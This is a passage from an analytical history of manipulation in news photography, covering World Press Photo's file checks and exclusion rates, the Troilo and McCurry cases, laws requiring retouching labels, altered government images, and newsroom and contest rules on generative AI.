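| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 19% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 15% |
| 2020 | not given | 27 photographers | 6 photographers | 33 photographers | not comparable |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 38 | 27% |

A World Press Photo spokeswoman told iMediaEthics that the organisation had requested files for 92 entries in the 2015 contest, that two photographers had not sent them, and that the jury had ruled out 20 entries, or 22 per cent. A year later the organisation reported that it had analysed 100 entries for that contest, also with 20 exclusions. It has not explained the difference between the two totals. TIME and Poynter (2015) quoted the same statement by Boering, one with 20 per cent and the other with 22.

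For 2016, the report lists 22 entries excluded for hiding content through toning "and four" for shifting the colours too far. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016) left out the four and gave an exclusion rate of 16 per cent. The plain reading is that the four were additional, which makes 26 exclusions for toning and 33 in all. If the four were among the 22, the total would be 29 and the rate 17 per cent. Either way, the rate fell slightly from 2015.

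The table omits figures for 2019 and 2021, although World Press Photo published technical reports covering both years. The list of earlier editions in its *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024) ends at 2021, so there was apparently no report for 2022 or 2023. World Press Photo's *2025 Contest jury report* (2025) and *2026 Contest jury report* (2026) explain why each winner won, but the organisation does not seem to have published a count of exclusions for either year.

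### Changed denominators

In the last column, failures jump after 2014, decline slowly until 2018 and then nearly double by 2024. Some of these changes come from how World Press Photo counted them.

The jump from 8 to 20 per cent is the least reliable part of the trend. Technicians checked only suspicious pictures in 2014, so they probably missed the kind of alterations that the full check found a year later. That change in checking could account for the whole increase, though the NPPA's ethics committee asked at the time whether more photojournalists now thought altering their work was justified. The decline from 20 to 15 per cent between 2015 and 2018 is also weak evidence, because with so few entries it could easily be chance.

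A gap as large as the one between 2018 and 2024 would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The denominators are similar. In 2018 World Press Photo asked for the files of 304 entries and checked the 159 that survived into the later rounds. In 2024 it asked for 380 and checked 141. It did not explain how it chose the 141, but the number is close to the 144 to 162 entries that would remain after the global jury's first cut under the 2026 procedure, so the analysts were probably checking the survivors, as in 2018, rather than a batch of suspicious entries. Dividing by the files requested would give a much smaller rise, from 8 per cent in 2018 to 10 per cent in 2024, but most of those entries were never checked.

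The mix of entries changed too. Failures are counted by entry, so one bad picture can count against an entire story. If photographers broke a rule in one picture out of 50, at random, 2 per cent of single pictures would fail, as would 18 per cent of ten-picture stories and about 45 per cent of 30-picture projects. Long-term projects, which can now contain up to 30 pictures, were one of eight categories in 2018 and one of the three that World Press Photo checked in 2024. Very long entries have probably become a larger share of the finalists, which alone would raise the failure rate.

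From 2018 to 2024, the share of checked entries excluded for alteration fell from 13 per cent to 6 per cent, while the share excluded for toning rose from 3 per cent to 21 per cent. Longer entries cannot explain these opposite changes, because they would raise both shares.

### Stricter juries

The jury decides whether an entry's toning breaks the rules, and exclusions for toning vary far more between contests than exclusions for alteration. After the 2017 contest, World Press Photo (2017) repeated its impression from the previous year that juries were becoming stricter about colour. The next jury excluded only four entries for toning, so there was no steady trend. World Press Photo changed the rule's wording between 2018 and 2024 to cover information anywhere in the picture. It also appoints new jurors for each contest, so the 2024 jury may simply have been much stricter than the 2018 jury.

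Photographers may also have changed. Those in the 2018 contest had had two years to learn the new rule. Some in 2024 were using new software, but only two of the 29 exclusions for toning involved heavy use of an AI tool for removing noise. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much was due to what photographers did and how much to what jurors would tolerate. The alteration column is a better guide to photographers' behaviour because analysts apply the same test each year. Between 4 and 13 per cent of the finalists have failed it.

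### Ignorance, carelessness and cheating

In April 2015 Boering thought that the rules were clear, especially about adding and removing things, but that World Press Photo had to explain better how it applied them. Mark Baker, who chaired the sports jury, told TIME that photographers "still haven't fully comprehended how strict the rules are".

Instruction did not stop photographers from making forbidden changes, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. Before the 2016 contest, World Press Photo made videos of forbidden changes, promoted them on social media and linked to them from the page where photographers submitted their work. People had viewed them 23,569 times by the time of the first technical report. Exclusions for alteration fell from 12 in 100 to 7 in 174 in 2016, but they doubled to 14 in 2017 and reached 20 in 2018, with the videos still online. World Press Photo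 noted in 2018 that several photographers had made almost exactly the changes shown in the videos. They had erased marks on skin, small objects, spots of reflected light, shadows, and things at the edge that they could not crop out. Some of them may never have watched the videos, but the ban on removing objects was short and hard to misunderstand.

McNally told the British Journal of Photography that a change might look like an accident until the jurors realised, "No, they're trying to deceive us here." World Press Photo disagreed, arguing that because the changes were so small, the photographers had not meant to mislead the jury about what a picture meant. That inference is only partly sound, because someone who paints out a shadow knows it was there and enters the picture anyway, whether or not the shadow affected the picture's meaning.

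The organisation also took it as a sign of good faith that 99 per cent of the photographers supplied their files in 2016. But even a cheat had reason to comply, because refusing would certainly lose them the prize, while sending the file only risked it. A better argument for good faith is that entrants knew their files would be checked. Someone planning to deceive would have little reason to clone out a light spot and then send the file that proved it.

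The photographers' explanations suggest carelessness and habit. Many apologised, and several said that they had sent the wrong file, one meant for a gallery, not for journalism. Boering told TIME that he understood why photographers kept several versions, since they now earned money in several ways, but warned them to be careful about which one they sent to a newspaper. He had also told Crawford that an editor or employee sometimes did the processing, but that the photographer was still responsible. Others admitted that they had converted colour pictures to black and white badly. World Press Photo said that such conversions caused much of the toning problem.

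That habit was partly commercial. Francesco Zizola won a second prize in 2016 with black-and-white pictures of migrants at sea, and a third place in another contest, Pictures of the Year, with the same work in colour. Zizola thought that black and white drew attention to people's eyes and feelings, but said that magazines and newspapers were reluctant to print it. He broke no rule, but a photographer who makes a separate version for juries has an extra opportunity to alter a picture too much, and no newspaper's desk will check that version.

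The four five-year bans are the strongest evidence that some photographers acted knowingly or did not care. Photographers excluded in 2015 received a letter with the evidence against them, so anyone excluded a second time had presumably had a clear warning. But the contest excluded more than a hundred entries between 2015 and 2018, and most of the other photographers seem to have been tidying their pictures as usual, assuming that such small changes did not count.

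None of these rates can be applied to news photography as a whole. The NPPA's committee asked whether photographers altered pictures every day or only for competitions. The contest's checks cannot settle this, because they compare the original with the entry and not with what a newspaper printed. Altered pictures could also be more common among finalists than among rejected entries. In 2024 World Press Photo requested files for its finalists, about 2 per cent of the entries in the categories it checked. Jurors had picked them partly for their looks, and a tidied picture may look better.

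### Secrecy

Knight had said in 2014 that photographers who fabricated pictures would probably get caught and be embarrassed. In 2015 World Press Photo announced that about a fifth of its finalists had failed its checks, but it refused to show the excluded pictures or name the photographers, so the public never learned who they were.

Critics objected that this taught nobody anything. In an open letter, *World Press Photo 2015 Controversy*, the photo editor Jim Colton congratulated the organisers on taking a stand but said they had done the profession a disservice. Photographers could not know how much toning was too much without seeing an example, he argued. He also pointed to a prize-winning series by Sarker Protick that, to his eye, looked nothing like reality, and asked why that was not alteration. Berman, a photographer who teaches at Columbia University, wanted the judging streamed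 live, as Pictures of the Year International did. She thought this would give excluded photographers a voice and protect jurors from accusations of favouritism. The NPPA's committee asked the excluded photographers to come forward and either defend their changes or admit a mistake.

World Press Photo responded with the videos and the technical reports. Its *What counts as manipulation* explains that the videos show the same kinds of change found in the excluded pictures, but made to photographs that nobody had entered. This was a fair answer to Colton about alteration, because any example of an erased shadow would serve equally well. It also answered the question about Protick, at least in principle, since the 2016 rules allow a picture to look as unreal as the photographer likes if the processing hides nothing.

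The answer is weaker for toning. Photographers can see a few clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable toning, but not the disputed cases that a jury debated. Those would be the most useful, particularly when one jury excludes four entries and another excludes 29. In 2026 the organisation still studied the files in confidence, and jurors had to sign an agreement never to discuss the entries, debates or decisions with anyone but fellow jurors.

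Withholding the names is defensible. Newspapers ended photographers' careers in news by naming them, and World Press Photo would have done the same to people who had erased a light spot, many of whom said they had sent the wrong file. Publicity might also have made entrants less willing to hand over originals, which the check depends on. But secrecy removes most of the deterrent. An excluded photographer loses a possible prize, currently €1,000 and a place in a worldwide exhibition, and keeps the reputation that a photographer dismissed by a newspaper would have lost. Employers and clients never hear of the exclusion, so they have no reason to check the photographer's other work, as the *Toledo Blade* did with Detrich's.

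Winners have less protection. World Press Photo named Rudik in 2010 because he already had the prize. It has since adopted a formal procedure for accusations that arrive after the awards. The accuser must submit a written statement with evidence. If the organisation decides to investigate, independent fact-checkers report to a small panel, which in 2026 included a lawyer. The panel must be unanimous to disqualify a winner, and if it cannot agree, the executive director decides. World Press Photo then publishes a statement.

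The first known use of this procedure, in 2017, concerned allegations that Hossein Fatemi had staged pictures in a prize-winning story about Iran. An independent investigator interviewed five people with direct knowledge of how he made the pictures, and the panel found too little evidence to establish a breach. World Press Photo published a long account of its reasoning but refused to release summaries of the interviews, because the witnesses had spoken in confidence and the organization did not want them to become targets on social media.

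## Pictures the rules did not reach

By 2015 the agencies, the leading newspapers and World Press Photo all punished photographers for adding or erasing things in news pictures. They had much less control over staged scenes, photographers who also sold their work as art, and pictures that governments and royal households made themselves. In advertising, hardly anyone tried to limit manipulation until legislators did.

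### A first prize for Charleroi

In February 2015, World Press Photo gave its first prize for stories on contemporary issues to the Italian photographer Giovanni Troilo. His ten pictures, titled "The Dark Heart of Europe", showed the Belgian city of Charleroi as a place of industrial decline, violence and furtive sex. In one, Troilo's cousin has sex with a woman in a parked car. Others show an old woman slumped over a table in a care home and a couple preparing for a sex party, with a woman in a cage.

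The mayor of Charleroi wrote to the organisers on 25 February, accusing Troilo of a "serious distortion of reality" and of staging several of the pictures. World Press Photo asked Troilo to explain how he had made them. He replied that some scenes had simply happened in front of his camera, while others were portraits he had set up openly with the people in them, as his captions disclosed (PetaPixel, *World Press Photo Stands By Its Decision for Award Despite Town’s Protests*, 2015). He had lit the scene in the car and had his cousin's permission to take the picture.

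On 1 March World Press Photo upheld the prize, reasoning that the cousin had planned to have sex in the car whether or not Troilo was there. Mueller, in *World Press Photo Says It Will Not Disqualify Questionable Winning Photos*, quotes its statement that photojournalists must not stage pictures "to show something that would otherwise have not taken place". The National Press Photographers Association objected that this seemed to let photographers set up any scene that would ordinarily occur. A day later World Press Photo replied that it had meant the opposite. It defined staging as something that would not have happened without the photographer's involvement, and said it allowed no exceptions. It acknowledged that its contest rules did not explicitly mention staging and referred entrants only to the general principles of the International Federation of Journalists.

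Under this definition, *National Geographic*'s photographer clearly staged his picture when he paid the camel riders to pass the pyramids a second time, even though they had really ridden by once. The definition was much harder to apply to Troilo. The organisers had to decide what the cousin would have done if Troilo had stayed at home, and only the people involved could tell them. The cousin may also have planned to have sex in a car, but not in a brightly lit one beside a photographer, and the definition leaves unclear which of those was the event.

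World Press Photo then learned that Troilo had photographed another scene, a painter working with live models, in the Brussels district of Molenbeek, 50 kilometres from Charleroi (The Japan Times, 2015). Troilo confirmed the location by telephone and email. Within days of defending the prize, the organisation revoked it for the whole story because he had submitted false information. 1854 Photography's *World Press withdraws more images* reproduces the decision. Troilo said he had made a mistake "out of distraction" while filling in the entry forms.

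iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo 1st Prize had 'serious distortion of reality'* quotes the Columbia Journalism Review's comparison with Al Capone, the gangster whom prosecutors could convict only of tax evasion. The comparison is fair. A photographer either was or was not in Charleroi, and one phone call settled it, whereas the organisers never found a way to settle the staging charge. Visa pour l'Image, a French photojournalism festival, refused to exhibit any of that year's winners in protest at what it regarded as staged pictures.

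Troilo's entry had presumably passed that year's check of original files, which cannot expose a staged scene. World Press Photo therefore revised its rules for 2016, adopting a code of ethics that forbade entrants to alter a scene by staging or re-enacting events and required them to disclose in the caption any influence they had on it. Independent fact-checkers had the five days between the jury's decision and the public announcement to check the winners' captions and metadata.

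The fact-checkers found no problems with any winner in 2016, although almost a fifth of the entries in the same contest had failed the file check. The results aren't directly comparable, because the fact-checkers saw only winners, who had already passed the file check. The fact-checkers also had a weaker method. A file analyst has a record that the camera made, while a fact-checker starts with the photographer's account and can test it only where someone else was present or some detail can be looked up.

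### Steve McCurry, "visual storyteller"

After the Troilo affair, Lars Boering, World Press Photo's managing director, said there had to be something between documentary photography and art, and he called it personal storytelling. A year later, one of the world's best-known photographers used much the same idea as a defence.

Steve McCurry, an American member of the photographers' agency Magnum, took the portrait known as "Afghan Girl" for a 1985 cover of *National Geographic*. In April 2016 the Italian photographer Paolo Viglione visited a McCurry exhibition and noticed a botched print of a street in Cuba, with part of a traffic sign sticking out of a passer-by's leg, according to PetaPixel's *Botched Steve McCurry Print Leads to Photoshop Scandal* (2016). Viglione wrote about it on his blog and said he had not meant to attack McCurry. At about the same time Gianmarco Maraviglia, who ran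 a small photojournalism agency, posted two versions of another McCurry picture on Facebook, one with two people missing. Within a month others had found dozens of manipulated pictures. McCurry's own blog, which held several years of his work, disappeared from the web, according to Sanders's *'Ethical lapse': McCurry's Photoshop scandal* (2016).

McCurry blamed the Cuban print on a laboratory technician who no longer worked for him. In Time's *Steve McCurry*, he then said he was now "a visual storyteller". He said he had stopped covering wars long ago and, apart from a short spell at a local newspaper in Pennsylvania, had always been a freelancer. He had felt free to do as he liked with his own pictures, he said, but now understood how confusing this was for people who still thought of him as a photojournalist. He promised to use Photoshop minimally from then on, even for pictures from personal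 trips.

The defence has some merit. Newsrooms had never tried to apply their rules to art prints, and McCurry's sold to collectors for tens of thousands of dollars. But he described himself this way only after other people had found the alterations, and Photocritic International (2016) pointed out that his blog had been calling him a photojournalist. Sean Elliot, who chaired the ethics committee of the National Press Photographers Association, argued that McCurry had to meet the standards of photojournalism because the public saw him as a photojournalist. Elliot's test is better than McCurry's, because a viewer who believes an altered picture of a Cuban street is misled whatever the photographer calls himself. But it is hard to enforce, because no one has the job of finding out how the public sees a photographer.

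Narciso Contreras lost his work at the Associated Press for removing one object from a picture, but McCurry had no employer who could dismiss him. The closest he had to one was *National Geographic*, whose director of photography, Sarah Leen, told Time that the magazine was proud of the pictures he had made on assignment. She said it collected every raw file from every assignment, looked at every frame and did all its own colour work. This was stricter than most newspapers' checks, but it covered only pictures made for the magazine, not a photographer's blog, exhibitions or prints.

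McCurry also pointed out that the magazine had altered one of his own pictures. In December 1984 it put his horizontal picture of a tailor in the Indian monsoon on its upright cover, and extended the water downwards to fill the space. He thought this appropriate because it kept the truth of the picture. Leen said that it belonged to a different era and would never happen now. The magazine made this change almost three years after it moved the pyramids, so the earlier complaints had evidently not stopped it from altering covers.

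### Labels for retouched bodies

Campbell's respondents accepted almost any manipulation in fashion photography. Without a professional norm to build on, legislators in several countries wrote their own rules for advertising because they thought pictures of impossibly thin or flawless people harmed young people's health.

In January 2016, France passed a law requiring commercial photographs to carry the words "Photographie retouchée" if image-processing software has been used to make a model's figure thinner or fuller. The fine for leaving out the words is €37,500, which can rise to 30 per cent of the advertising spending (French Business Law, *Article L2133-2*). The requirement took effect on 1 October 2017, and the words must be accessible, legible and clearly distinct from the advertising message (Mondaq, 2017). The law's stated aim, quoted by the law firm CMS, was to combat dangerous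 ideals of the body and so help prevent eating disorders.

The French rule covers only changes to the model's silhouette, so an advertiser can erase wrinkles, scars or acne without a label. It applies to advertising on posters, online, in the press and in mailings, according to French Business Law's *Article R2133-4 of the French Public Health Code*. A fashion spread that a magazine commissions for its own pages therefore appears to fall outside the rule, even though the same people may see both.

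Norway went further with a text its parliament approved in June 2021, which covers any change to a body's shape, size or skin by retouching or other manipulation. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 146* (2021) makes both the advertiser and whoever designs the advertisement responsible. The rule took effect on 1 July 2022. According to the fact-checking site Mimikama, the standard label should fill about 7 per cent of the image, in the upper left corner, and influencers who advertise on social media must use it too. The Norwegian Consumer Authority says the rule is meant partly to make viewers aware that the person in the picture differs from reality, and partly to make advertisers retouch less.

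There is little sign that it has done either. Seven months after the rule began, Zubi (2023), in *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, found that some brands were using the label but that it did not appear on influencers' feeds. Zubi could not tell whether influencers had stopped editing their bodies in pictures or were hiding it. Ritchin's icon had left readers with the same doubt about unmarked pictures. The Norwegian trade site Kom24 reported that the authorities had carried out two inspections in a little over three years and had punished nobody. The authority still believed the rule had a preventive effect. The duty does not cover people generated entirely with AI, so a company can avoid the label by using one of them instead of a real person.

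An inspector who has only the finished advertisement faces the same difficulty as a photo editor who has only the finished picture. *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om markedsføring* (Dehnhardt, Bech-Nielsen and Mark, 2024), a bill from three members of the Danish parliament, proposed a label like Norway's. The consumer ombudsman could demand the original picture for comparison, much as World Press Photo does. Refusing would be an offence, subject to the right not to incriminate oneself. The bill also drew the line between changes more exactly than most newsroom codes do. A narrower waist, larger lips or a removed stretch mark would need a label, while a different hair colour, better lighting or removed red-eye would not. The ombudsman was not expected to pursue small changes such as removing a single pimple.

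Even that bill would have covered only some advertising. Under European rules, a German company that advertises online to Danes generally has to follow German marketing law, not Danish law. The bill's sponsors argued that a label would still help, because Danes see many advertisements from Danish firms and many on buses and in magazines.

These laws have an advantage over the press codes because they bind people who never agreed to them. But Norway has enforced its law so little that advertisers there risk less by breaking it than a staff photographer risked by breaking a newspaper's code.

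### Checking a handout

News agencies also distribute handout pictures from palaces, ministries and companies, because their own photographers often cannot attend the events. Editors can examine a handout's details and metadata, as they would with any doubtful picture, and search for other photographs of the same scene.

A news agency checking a handout picture usually lacks the original file and cannot insist on seeing it. It can order its own photographer to hand over a raw file and dismiss one who refuses, but it can only ask a palace or a ministry. If the answer is no, the agency can only decline to distribute the picture. It may also find no other photographs for comparison, because institutions often supply handouts when nobody else was allowed in.

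Iran had a series of failed missile tests and in 2008 edited a picture to try to pass off one of the tests as a success, according to Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone*. No photo editor could dismiss the person responsible. The false picture was also more serious than anything the dismissed photographers, including Adnan Hajj, had done, because it concerned a country's military strength and came from the government that wanted people to believe in that strength.

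### The Princess of Wales and the kill notice

In March 2024 the desks faced a milder version of the problem when the Princess of Wales's household released a photograph of her with her children. Several agencies distributed it, decided that it had been retouched more than they allowed, and sent out kill notices.

The agency sends a kill notice to clients over the same connection as the picture and withdraws its own copy so that nobody else can download it. It may supply a corrected version, as Reuters did with Hajj's picture of smoke over Beirut. Clients comply because they pay for a feed they can trust, and because a newspaper that keeps running a picture its supplier has withdrawn must take the blame itself. The notice can stop further distribution almost at once, but it cannot recall printed newspapers and does not reach people who found the picture on social media.

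The agencies were not accusing the family of faking an event. An article in The Conversation stressed that the picture had failed the agencies' limits on editing but was not necessarily fake or made by AI. Getty, for example, lets photographers adjust colour slightly, correct red eyes and remove traces of lens dust. The ban on retouching covers posed portraits too. AFP's rule forbids editing that gives "a misleading or false picture of events", which a tidied family portrait may not do. The agencies withdrew the picture anyway, holding the royal household to the same flat ban as their own photographers.

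This was one of the strongest demonstrations of the agencies' power, since they applied their rule to people they did not employ. It worked because the household wanted newspapers and broadcasters to carry its pictures and had something to lose when the agencies publicly rejected one. The agencies would have less power over a source that did not mind rejection.

### The White House's arrest picture

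On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), a fact check by the Associated Press, gives the sequence. At 10.21 that morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph on X in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. At 10.54 the White House account posted an altered version in which she is crying.

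The fact-checkers concluded that the two pictures showed the same moment. The badge on the agent behind Levy Armstrong hung in exactly the same position in both, and the same lights showed through a curtain beside her head. Her lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had been calm throughout. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. Hany Farid told CBS News that someone had probably used AI to alter the picture. The altered image carried no watermark or other sign that it had been changed, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

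Readers could compare the two versions even more easily than they could with O.J. Simpson's police photograph in 1994, because another member of the same government had published the original 33 minutes earlier. *Time* reassured its readers after the Simpson picture, but White House spokesman Kaelan Dorr wrote that "the memes will continue".

David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue,’ but misinformation experts say* (Huamani, 2026) that calling the picture a meme seemed intended to present it as a joke and so deflect criticism. The administration had posted many AI images before, but those were plainly cartoonish and this one looked real. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's online work, thought that people who spent their lives online would recognise a meme at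 once, but that their grandparents might not and would ask their families about it. His remark weakens the defence that the picture was only a meme, because it means some viewers would take it for a record of the arrest.

A kill notice from a news agency would not have mattered, because the White House had not needed an agency to distribute the picture. The Associated Press could only tell its readers and clients that the picture was false and show them why.

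The same thing happened again in September 2026, when President Trump posted on Truth Social, the social network he founded, a picture of the arrival of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Both first ladies had apparently been erased, leaving only the aide Natalie Harp in the background, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*. Madsen (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, could show readers what was missing by setting the picture beside a genuine photograph that Brendan Smialowski of the news agency AFP had taken on the tarmac.

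### Publishing without a photo desk

Photo desks could impose their rules on outsiders because outsiders needed the desks to reach the public. A ministry that wanted its picture in the world's newspapers had to get it past an agency editor. Once the ministry had millions of followers of its own, the editor could still refuse the picture, but the public could see it anyway. Newspapers often had to reproduce it to explain what was wrong with it.

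Social media also changed the consequences of being caught. A newspaper that faked a picture risked losing its readers' trust, and an agency risked losing its clients. Henry told Huamani that a fierce reaction was all the better for the White House because it helped a post spread. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, added that platforms tend to favour extreme content, and that officials who post unlabelled synthetic pictures give others in power permission to do the same. If they are right, a fact check may increase the audience for the picture it corrects.

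The most useful thing the desks can still do about a government's pictures is to send photographers and keep their files, as the AFP photograph of Xi's arrival showed, but this is expensive. Early in 2026 the *Washington Post* laid off all nine of its staff photographers and half of its photo editors in a single round. The National Press Photographers Association said that every such loss meant one less person to document realities that challenge official accounts.

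An independent record also helps only if people believe it. After Border Patrol officers shot dead Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026, a retired general shared an AI-altered image in which Pretti held a gun. Several verified videos showed that he had been holding a phone. Then a genuine video emerged of Pretti kicking the tail light of a federal vehicle 11 days before the shooting. Many social media users dismissed it as AI-generated, although longer footage from the same day confirmed it.

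## Generative AI reaches news photography, 2022 to 2026

Brian Walski and Adnan Hajj both needed real photographs to make their fakes. In 2022 OpenAI, Midjourney and Stability AI each released an image generator, a program that makes a new picture from a written description. By March 2023 invented pictures of Donald Trump's arrest were causing controversy online, according to DW, although he had not yet been arrested.

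Developers train these programs by adding random speckle to millions of captioned pictures and teaching the program to predict the speckle so it can be removed. To make a picture, the program starts with only speckle and removes a little at a time, guided by a description, until a picture is left. The result need not contain a piece of any single photograph, so a search for duplicated regions finds nothing. If the event is invented, editors also have no other photographs of it to compare with the picture. They can still ask for the original camera file, which a generated picture does not have.

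Contest juries were among the first to be fooled by AI-generated images. In 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with one and refused the prize, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title after scientists spot telltale signs* (2026). The organisers first accused Eldagsen of misleading them, then edited their statement to remove the accusation.

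### Enhancement and invention in the same tools

Adobe put a similar technique into Photoshop in May 2023. A user of its Generative Fill tool outlines part of a photograph and types what should appear there, and the tool generates pixels that match the surrounding light and texture. Allan Detrich covered a stranger's legs with grass by hand, which Generative Fill would have done in seconds. Any code that forbids adding and removing content already forbids such edits.

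Photographers also use AI to improve a picture's technical quality, and the old codes offer less guidance on this. Pictures taken in poor light are grainy. Older software removes this grain, called noise, by averaging neighbouring pixels, which also blurs fine detail. Newer software is trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures to estimate the clean version. At a low setting it mostly removes grain, but at a high setting it has to fill in texture hidden by the noise, such as strands of hair, based on other people's pictures.

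Doubling the width and height of a 24-megapixel photograph produces 96 million pixels, of which 72 million are new. Simple software fills in the new pixels by averaging the ones around them, which makes the picture look soft. An AI enlarger adds sharp detail that is plausible but may be wrong, such as brickwork on a wall that was plastered.

Digital cameras have long calculated some pixels, normally from measurements of the same scene, but an AI enlarger also relies on what other scenes looked like. This difference is a reasonable place to draw the line for news pictures, because a viewer may want to know what a distant face or number plate looked like. The line is not perfectly clear, because some software now uses trained programs to fill in the colours too.

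Some cameras have also begun to generate parts of the image. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, released in 2025, uses a generative model to fill in detail at very long zoom, so even the original file may contain things the sensor never recorded.

Newsrooms can alter pictures improperly while doing routine production work. In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News apologised for showing an altered picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, with enlarged breasts and a bare midriff. Nine blamed Photoshop's automation, which its staff had used to resize the picture. Adobe replied that a person would have had to approve such changes. In 1982 *National Geographic* had likewise moved the pyramids in a picture to make it fit a format.

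### World Press Photo's reversal of November 2023

In November 2023, after nearly a decade of checking its finalists' files, World Press Photo decided to allow some AI-generated content in its contest. It did so only in Open Format, a category for work that combines photographs with other techniques. Several winners in that category had laid drawings and text over their pictures, and World Press Photo argued that it made no sense to limit the tools used to make these non-photographic parts. Photographs had to remain the source and central part of the work, and the contest still barred wholly generated entries. Entrants had to declare whether they had used generative AI and how much.

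In the same announcement, World Press Photo said that AI tools cannot create photographs, because a photograph records light from a physical moment. It publicised the change by posting AI images on Instagram and asking whether one like them could win, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). Daniel Etter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, replied, "You just made my WPP award feel like a worthless piece of metal." Scores of photojournalists signed an open letter arguing that generated images lack the connection to the real world that is the core of journalism.

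On 20 November, after criticism, World Press Photo banned generated images and generative fill in Open Format and thanked critics for their feedback (*Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*, 2023). Joumana El Zein Khoury, the executive director, repeated the decision on Facebook the next day, according to Digital Camera World's *World Press Photo relents and bans AI-generated images from its 2024 contest*. World Press Photo also added a note to the archived announcement, saying that it had not consulted representatives of the photo agency Magnum and the National Press Photographers Association about the contest rules, though they had helped it write ethical standards for AI.

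The original proposal was more defensible than the reaction suggests. If a photographer may paint over a picture, it is hard to say why a generated overlay is worse. The strongest objection is that viewers can see paint but may mistake a realistic generated background for part of the photograph. The proposed rule required entrants to disclose AI use to the organisers but did not specify how exhibition visitors would find out.

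### The contest rules in force

Under its 2026 rules, World Press Photo disqualifies any entry that contains generated images or generative fill. It allows AI enhancement tools only if they do not change the image significantly, add new information to it or remove information that the camera captured. Noise reduction, automatic adjustments of brightness and colour, and tools that select an object for separate adjustment are permitted "up to a certain extent", which the organisers and the global jury decide. The rules ban AI enlargers, including Adobe's Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI.

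Adobe's noise remover and its enlarger work in much the same way, so the reasons for treating them differently are more practical than principled. Enlarging always creates pixels, and photojournalists seldom need it. Noise reduction has mild settings that photographers working at night depend on, and a ban on it would have been hard to apply because cameras reduce noise themselves when they save a JPEG.

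World Press Photo accepts only single frames, which excludes panoramas that a camera or phone stitches together. Phones often merge several exposures into one picture without telling the user, and the contest also limits smartphone features, according to *World Press Photo bans AI generated images tightens editing rules*.

The 2024 contest was the first after the reversal. World Press Photo's *2024 Technical Report* (2024) attributes two of the 38 exclusions to heavy use of AI noise reduction, which the organisers said adds new information at its maximum setting. Forensic analysts also examined three Open Format entries suspected during judging of containing generative AI, but found none.

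Those low numbers do not show that photographers avoided AI. The organisers do not routinely check Open Format entries for manipulation, so the analysts saw only the three that had aroused suspicion. The evidence is better in the other categories, where the analysts had original files to compare. Someone with a wholly generated picture would have had to fabricate a convincing raw file or seven consecutive frames.

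### What the agencies and newspapers forbid

The Associated Press issued guidance on generative AI in August 2023. AP based it on an existing rule, "we do not alter any elements of our photos, video or audio," and concluded that staff may not use generative AI to add or remove anything. Vincent Alabiso had made the same argument about Photoshop in 1990. AP also refuses to distribute generated images that it knows or suspects are false depictions of reality. If a generated image is itself the subject of a story, AP may use it with a clear label in the caption.

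Amanda Barrett, AP's vice president for standards, presented the guidance as a way to use AI with care, according to Poynter (2023). AP revised its guidelines in July 2026. The permitted uses listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) all involve language, such as translation, transcription, headlines and document summaries, and a journalist must review everything the software produces.

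Other organisations could apply rules they already had. Reuters' ban on additions and deletions covers generative fill just as it covered Content-Aware Fill. The *New York Times*'s long-standing integrity guidelines require pictures purporting to show reality to be "genuine in every way" and forbid adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects. World Press Photo's rules use the same five verbs. AFP's wording is looser and forbids misleading edits, but AFP held the Princess of Wales's portrait to a stricter standard in 2024.

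These rules differ more on noise reduction and enlargement than on generated people or objects. Reuters' old ban covers deleting something from a photo, but it is unclear whether sharper eyelashes count as an addition. World Press Photo's test of new information is clearer on this point than the older bans, though its jury still has to judge how much noise reduction is too much.

American journalists are also revising the general code that many of them pin up in their newsrooms. In June 2026 a committee of the Society of Professional Journalists met to redraft the society's ethics code, which it had last changed 12 years earlier. According to Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, AI was the first reason for the revision. The 967-word draft is voluntary and unenforceable, like every earlier version. In July Columbia Journalism Review's *How to develop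 AI guidelines* (2026) was still advising newsroom leaders on how to write their own rules.

Researchers led by TJ Thomson of RMIT University in Melbourne interviewed 20 people who worked as photo editors or in similar jobs at 16 leading media organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States. *Researchers say media need generative AI policies* (2024) reports that just over a third of the organisations, which would be six of the 16, had an AI policy that specifically covered images. Five barred staff from generating images, though three of these barred only photorealistic ones. Other organisations allowed generated images in stories about AI. Many of the editors were happy to use AI for illustrations that nobody would mistake for photographs.

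The sample is small, and the study was published in April 2024, so more newsrooms have probably written policies since. The answers resemble those of the magazine editors whom Sheila Reaves interviewed for her 1991 study, who agreed only about news pictures. Thomson argued that an outright ban would put an organisation at a competitive disadvantage and be almost impossible to enforce. The claim about enforcement is too strong for staff photographers, whose editors can demand the original file, but it is right for pictures from outside the newsroom. Editors in the study said that the images they receive do not always come with information about how they were edited, so a news site may publish AI content without knowing it.

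### How a provenance record works

Provenance records are meant to supply that missing information. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC founded in 2021, publishes the main technical standard. The public name for its records is Content Credentials.

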